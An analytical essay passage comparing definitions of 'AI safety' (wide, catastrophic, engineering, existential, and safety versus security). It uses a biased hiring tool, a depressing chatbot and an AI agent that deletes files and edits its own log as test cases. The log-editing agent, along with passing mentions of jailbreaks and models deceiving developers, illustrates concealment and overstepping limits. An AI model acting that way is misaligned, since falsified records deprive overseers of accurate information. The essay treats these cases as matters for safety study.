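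Harding and Kirk-Giannini in effect compare 26 with 19. The advantage comes from choosing projects well. A wide field that chose badly would do worse than either, and two separately named fields would do as well as one if the funder compared all their projects.

They could reply that the name affects how people choose. They say that a concept reduces harm only indirectly, through decisions about priorities and which experts to consult. That is plausible, but they support this claim about how funders and officials behave with reasoning rather than data.

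Critics' best argument against a narrow definition is that it favours people who already share its assumptions. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a present-day chatbot, and one adds that the results will probably carry over to far more dangerous systems. If safety research means only work on catastrophic risks, only that team has done any, although the other has learned just as much. Most teams that add such a claim will be ones that already worry about catastrophe.

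*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of where research on race and AI falls, uses a narrow definition of AI safety that covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It does so because that definition determines which risks lead to action under AI developers' own safety frameworks. A developer could follow such a framework fully and still sell the hiring tool.

A wide term can be just as convenient for companies as a narrow one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a company could talk about future catastrophes while resisting rules on present harms. But under a wide definition, a company could fix some present harms, advertise its progress on "AI safety" and neglect the problem of agents that edit their own logs. The Future of Life Institute's report card is useful partly because it grades current harms and existential safety separately, since averaging the two would hide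 the low grades for existential safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also recommend that researchers on both kinds of harm share conferences, and that AI companies stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams. In March 2024, Semafor reported that Google had already done something similar, moving 90 percent of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team. A merger like this might lead staff to consider ethical questions about more products, or it might leave nobody in particular responsible for those questions.

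### Would catastrophes lose priority?

People who fear extinction worry that under the wide definition, preventing it may get less attention because it would have to compete with fixing chatbots and loan decisions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. A community that ranks work by merit will still put it first if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case giving it priority was making people less safe.

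The answer works if people can judge merit about equally well for both kinds of harm, but they usually can't. A company can compare its hiring tool's decisions before and after a repair, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a piece of research prevented. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that research on existing systems is easier to assess, and they treat this as a reason to include it. But it could also lead a committee ranking by merit to favour whatever it can measure. Governments often deal with this problem by giving rare disasters their own budget, so that flood defences don't compete with pothole repairs every year.

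A protected budget also has a drawback, because people whose jobs depend on one danger have less reason to notice if it is smaller than they thought.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli ask how the word "safety" came to cover so much. They borrow an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that words for harm tend to take on broader meanings over time, and called this concept creep. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against someone weaker. The word later came to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or sending cruel messages online, and milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act between equals.

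Fearnley and Habli think "safety" has done the same in AI. They start from the safety-science definition, which concerns unacceptable risks to health, property and the environment. They say the word has moved outward from there to injustice and human extinction, and downward to emotional wellbeing. They attribute this to what AI can do. A nuclear power station's control system could not reject a job applicant or keep a lonely person company, so its engineers did not have to decide whether those were matters of safety.

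They support their history with quotations from government bodies, research organisations and individual researchers, but do not measure how often people used the word in each sense. Their evidence about emotional harm includes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which mental health deteriorated in more than 34.4 percent of simulated users who talked to chatbots that play characters. That figure is therefore not a rate of harm among real people.

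Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether the expansion is good overall, but they name two benefits. First, people who assess an AI system look for more kinds of harm and may notice how those harms interact. Second, because "safe" could mean so many things, a developer writing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) has to say which harms the argument covers, whom they affect and why the remaining risk is acceptable. This second benefit depends on somebody insisting on an answer, since a developer can also use the vagueness to avoid giving one.

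Critics of a wide definition say it causes quarrels and makes the term cover too much. After the 2023 summit, John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that the Bletchley Declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, asked readers to imagine that America's workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and reduce carbon emissions. Some researchers do not want to be associated with effective altruism or predictions of extinction, and resent sharing a name with people who are. Fearnley and Habli add that mixing safety with other good qualities makes it harder to see when improving one has made another worse.

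Albergotti's comparison is persuasive for agencies, which have limited staff and legal powers, but less so for research, because a field can be much wider than any one institution. Medicine, for example, covers both broken legs and depression, though different specialists usually treat them.

### Is safety science a fair starting point?

Whether a word's meaning has crept depends on which earlier meaning it is compared with. Fearnley and Habli give three reasons for starting with the definition of safety used in safety science: many researchers describe AI safety as a continuation of that field, international standards for cars and electronic equipment rely on the definition, and it is clear enough to measure later changes against.

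This is reasonable for the word "safety" in general. The phrase "AI safety" has a different history, because many of the people who first used it were worried about superintelligent machines. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that the catastrophic definition is as old as the phrase. If they are right, the phrase covered extinction from the beginning and ordinary accidents and injustice only later, so a history starting from the early forums would show creep in almost the opposite direction.

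It is also odd to treat extinction as a new kind of harm, since it would consist largely of people dying, which safety engineers have always tried to prevent. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human freedom and purpose. That is true of some scenarios, such as those where people survive but no longer control their future. But if a machine killed everyone, the harm would be new only in its cause and scale.

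The traditional definition of safety has also widened. Habli, writing alone, says that safety engineers traditionally dealt with physical injury, then damage to property, and only more recently added psychological health and the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which is about safety cases for advanced AI, likewise describes a field that has debated a widening range of harms for years. Fearnley and Habli's baseline definition includes severe psychological injury, so it may cover a chatbot that drives somebody into a serious depression, although they list depression among their examples of creep.

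Engineers disagree on how to define safety. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of a tolerable level of risk. In their view, calling a system safe means claiming it will avoid losses in every situation its designers foresaw, and one failure refutes that claim. By that standard, a car is unsafe if a foreseen fault kills one person in a billion miles, even if people willingly accept the risk.

Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that other definitions exist and chose theirs because it dominates in industry. Their definition is useful for measuring change, but calling the later uses "creep" suggests that they depart from a proper meaning, which the history doesn't support.

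### Engineers who want the word back

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, wants to keep the older meaning because people who buy and approve dangerous equipment rely on it. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), she argues that AI researchers confuse safety with alignment. A system is aligned if it does what people want, which engineers would call meeting a requirement. Safety concerns the harm a system might do, whether it meets its requirements or fails to.

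She illustrates this with a self-driving car. The car is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross into a lane if this would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply. A car could carry out its passenger's wishes perfectly and still cause a crash. Similarly, a military system could pick out exactly the buildings its commander wanted to hit and still kill the families living in them.

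Khlaaf and Myers West fear that loose language will lead people to use such systems. Under industrial standards, engineers assign each safety function to one of four levels according to how often it may fail when needed. The permitted failure rate is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at the lowest level and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at the highest. An AI company that promises its model won't undermine safety measures gives no comparable number. An officer who reads that the model has a "safety case" might still assume it meets the military's usual standard.

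They also think that using the term loosely has made safety easier to mock. J. D. Vance, for example, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and contrasted it with building reliable power plants, though safety engineering helps make those plants reliable.

This argument is strong for terms with an established technical meaning, such as "safety case", but weaker as a reason to give engineers the whole phrase "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of an AI agent that acts on its own, so a field limited to engineering methods would neglect one of the dangers people most want it to study. Khlaaf and Myers West would also assess safety only for a particular use. That makes sense for a weapon or a medical device, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to decide whether to release it before knowing most of its uses.

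### Naming the danger

A simpler proposal is to use the term "AI safety" less often. Anthony Aguirre's advice to Semafor, to name the specific worry, has no downside and would prevent many misunderstandings. If a speaker says "deepfakes", for example, listeners don't have to guess whether the worry is fraud or extinction.

People still need general words for some purposes. An institute that studies many dangers needs a name, and one that listed them would go out of date. In 2020, few people would have thought to list agents that leave messages for one another on a hidden message board. A general term also reminds people to look for dangers that have no name yet.

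"Existential safety" is more specific than "AI safety" and more general than "deepfakes". Critch and Krueger chose to write about extinction rather than global catastrophes in general, partly because it is a fairly concrete outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid. They thought that fairness and accountability could also become matters of survival if AI grew powerful enough, though people often leave them out of AI safety because they rarely involve physical danger. They compared this to today's human institutions, which can endanger the public if people do not run them ethically and with good judgement.

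The term sorts research by the size of the worst outcome, so it doesn't help much with small events. People disagree about whether an agent that edits a log has anything to do with extinction, because they make different predictions about later agents.

New terms also change meaning. David Krueger writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that "AI alignment" became popular as a name for the problem of stopping a superintelligent system from killing everyone. Recently a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. A separate term keeps its meaning only while the people who use it agree on what it excludes, and as it becomes popular, people who don't agree start using it.

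### Safety and security

Engineers in other fields often separate "safety" from "security", and several writers want to do the same for AI, though they draw the line in different places.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety deals with harm that nobody meant to cause, and security deals with deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that Bob can repeat the calculation and notice if noise has changed a letter. The checksum is useless against Eve, an attacker. Unlike noise, she can adapt to Alice's precautions, so she alters the message and calculates a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

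*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two mainly by what needs protection. Safety protects the world from the system, while security protects the system from attackers. This distinction helps explain a dispute about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Some critics see little to worry about because the bomb-making instructions that jailbroken models produce are too crude to use. Even if they are right, the jailbreak is a security failure because somebody has broken a safeguard. It could become a safety failure too when a more capable model gives better instructions.

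The two definitions can classify ordinary misuse differently. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a fraudulent email, and the model complies because it has no safeguard against this. Lin and colleagues would call this a security problem because of the criminal's intention. It looks more like a safety problem under the other definition, because nobody has damaged the model and the harm falls on the outside world.

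Qi and colleagues care more about whether "safety" and "security" together cover every risk than about where the line between them is drawn. An American government programme that funded research on safe AI systems explicitly excluded work on defending them against adversaries. Nuclear negotiators also handled safety and security separately, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has since suggested that the two communities work together more. If researchers ask for "AI safety" laws without saying that they also mean defence against hackers, officials who are used to the distinction may leave that defence out.

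In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) uses the distinction between safety and security to criticise AI companies, and contrasts the two in three ways. People measure safety against the risk society will tolerate, but security against a policy written by the system's owner. Safety belongs to a whole system, including its users, while security is often a boundary around one part. Work on safety can stop when the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change, but defence against an opponent who adapts can never stop. Singhal writes that a gun in a locked safe is secure, but a society is safe from guns because of its laws, training and customs.

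Singhal argues that, by this test, the safety frameworks AI companies publish mostly provide security. The companies decide which abilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are enough, then check whether the model stays within those limits. A model that deceives its developer has broken the developer's policy, but the public learns little from that about whether the risk to them is acceptable.

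Singhal is right that companies should not be the only judges of acceptable risk, and Khlaaf and Myers West make much the same point without calling the frameworks "security". But Singhal's relabelling goes too far, because limits on help with biological weapons are meant to protect people outside the company, whoever wrote them. Singhal also accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce real risks.

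Replacing "safety" with "security" would not end the confusion either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a proposed research agenda, notes that "AI security" can refer to protecting AI systems from hackers or to the effects of advanced AI on national security. Britain's AI Security Institute does some work on both and also studies models that misbehave without an attacker.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) argues that this hides gaps in arguments about whether an AI system is fit for use. A critic of such an argument might think that engineers missed a fault or that they underestimated an attacker, and readers have to work out which from the context. An attack that would defeat a safety argument may then go unmentioned. Separate words therefore help engineers and critics say exactly what could go wrong, even if neither word is a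 good name for the whole field.

### The three cases

The table applies the proposals to the hiring tool, the chatbot and the agent that edits its log. Most entries are interpretations, because few of the writers discuss cases exactly like these.

| Proposal | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot and depression | Agent that edits its log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All harm reduction** | AI safety | AI safety | AI safety |
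| **Future catastrophes** | Outside | Outside | AI safety, if the aim is to prevent a later catastrophe |
| **Engineering methods** | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |
| **Safety science, as Fearnley and Habli define it** | Outside | Inside if the harm is severe | Inside if it could lead to injury or damage |
| **Existential safety** | Outside | Outside | Inside only if it bears on human survival |
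| **Specific names** | Discrimination | Psychological harm | Concealment |
| **Safety or security, by intent** | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| **Safety or security, by Singhal's contrasts** | Safety | Safety | Security |

Even the engineers disagree about whether bias like the hiring tool's falls under the old meaning of safety. Fearnley and Habli treat biased hiring as an addition to that meaning. Khlaaf, who wants to preserve the old meaning, uses a biased language model as her example of a hazard. She rates its severity as "critical" because discrimination could injure several people or lead to serious errors about many. She puts its likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

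Her approach would make a company look for bias before anyone complained. But it also fits discrimination awkwardly, because safety engineers ask how much risk is acceptable, and few people would want a company to set an acceptable level of discrimination against women. Laws and regulators already cover discrimination, so a rejected applicant may gain little from calling the problem "AI safety".

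Even the wide definition misses part of what is wrong here. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude work on justice, legitimate power and openness that does not aim to reduce harm. A woman who would have lost the job to a better candidate anyway still has reason to object that the tool marked her down for her sex. She also has reason to want an explanation, even though giving her one might not prevent any harm.

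For the chatbot, it is hard to decide how much harm counts as a safety failure. Under the older definition, a severe depression probably counts and one sad evening does not. But a chatbot can do a lot of harm in total while barely changing each person's odds. If it raised 10 million users' yearly chance of becoming depressed from 8 percent to 8.1 percent (both figures are invented), another 10,000 people would become depressed, and a doctor could not tell which of them the chatbot had affected. This is a good reason for "safety" to include small effects on mood when a product has millions of users, provided that researchers measure the effects in real people.

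The choice of word matters most for the agent, because no older body of law or research deals with machines that hide what they have done. Under the wide definition, studying it is plainly safety research, but that does not settle its priority. Its importance under the catastrophic definition depends on a forecast. Lin and colleagues would put it under safety because no person attacked anything, and Qi and colleagues also list uncontrolled rogue AI there. For Singhal, the agent has broken a limit set by its developer, and another developer might have set a different one.

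That is true of the deleted files, since a different company might have allowed the agent to delete them, but it is less true of the log. Supervisors need accurate records to prevent accidents of every kind, so an agent that falsifies them makes the whole system more dangerous, whatever the company's policy is. Khlaaf's definition of a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm is helpful here, although she and Myers West doubted in 2025 that such behaviour was much of a threat. A false log is a hazard even if nobody has been harmed yet. An engineer can call it that without deciding whether the agent is an early sign of catastrophe, and someone who expects the next agent to be worse can use the same word.
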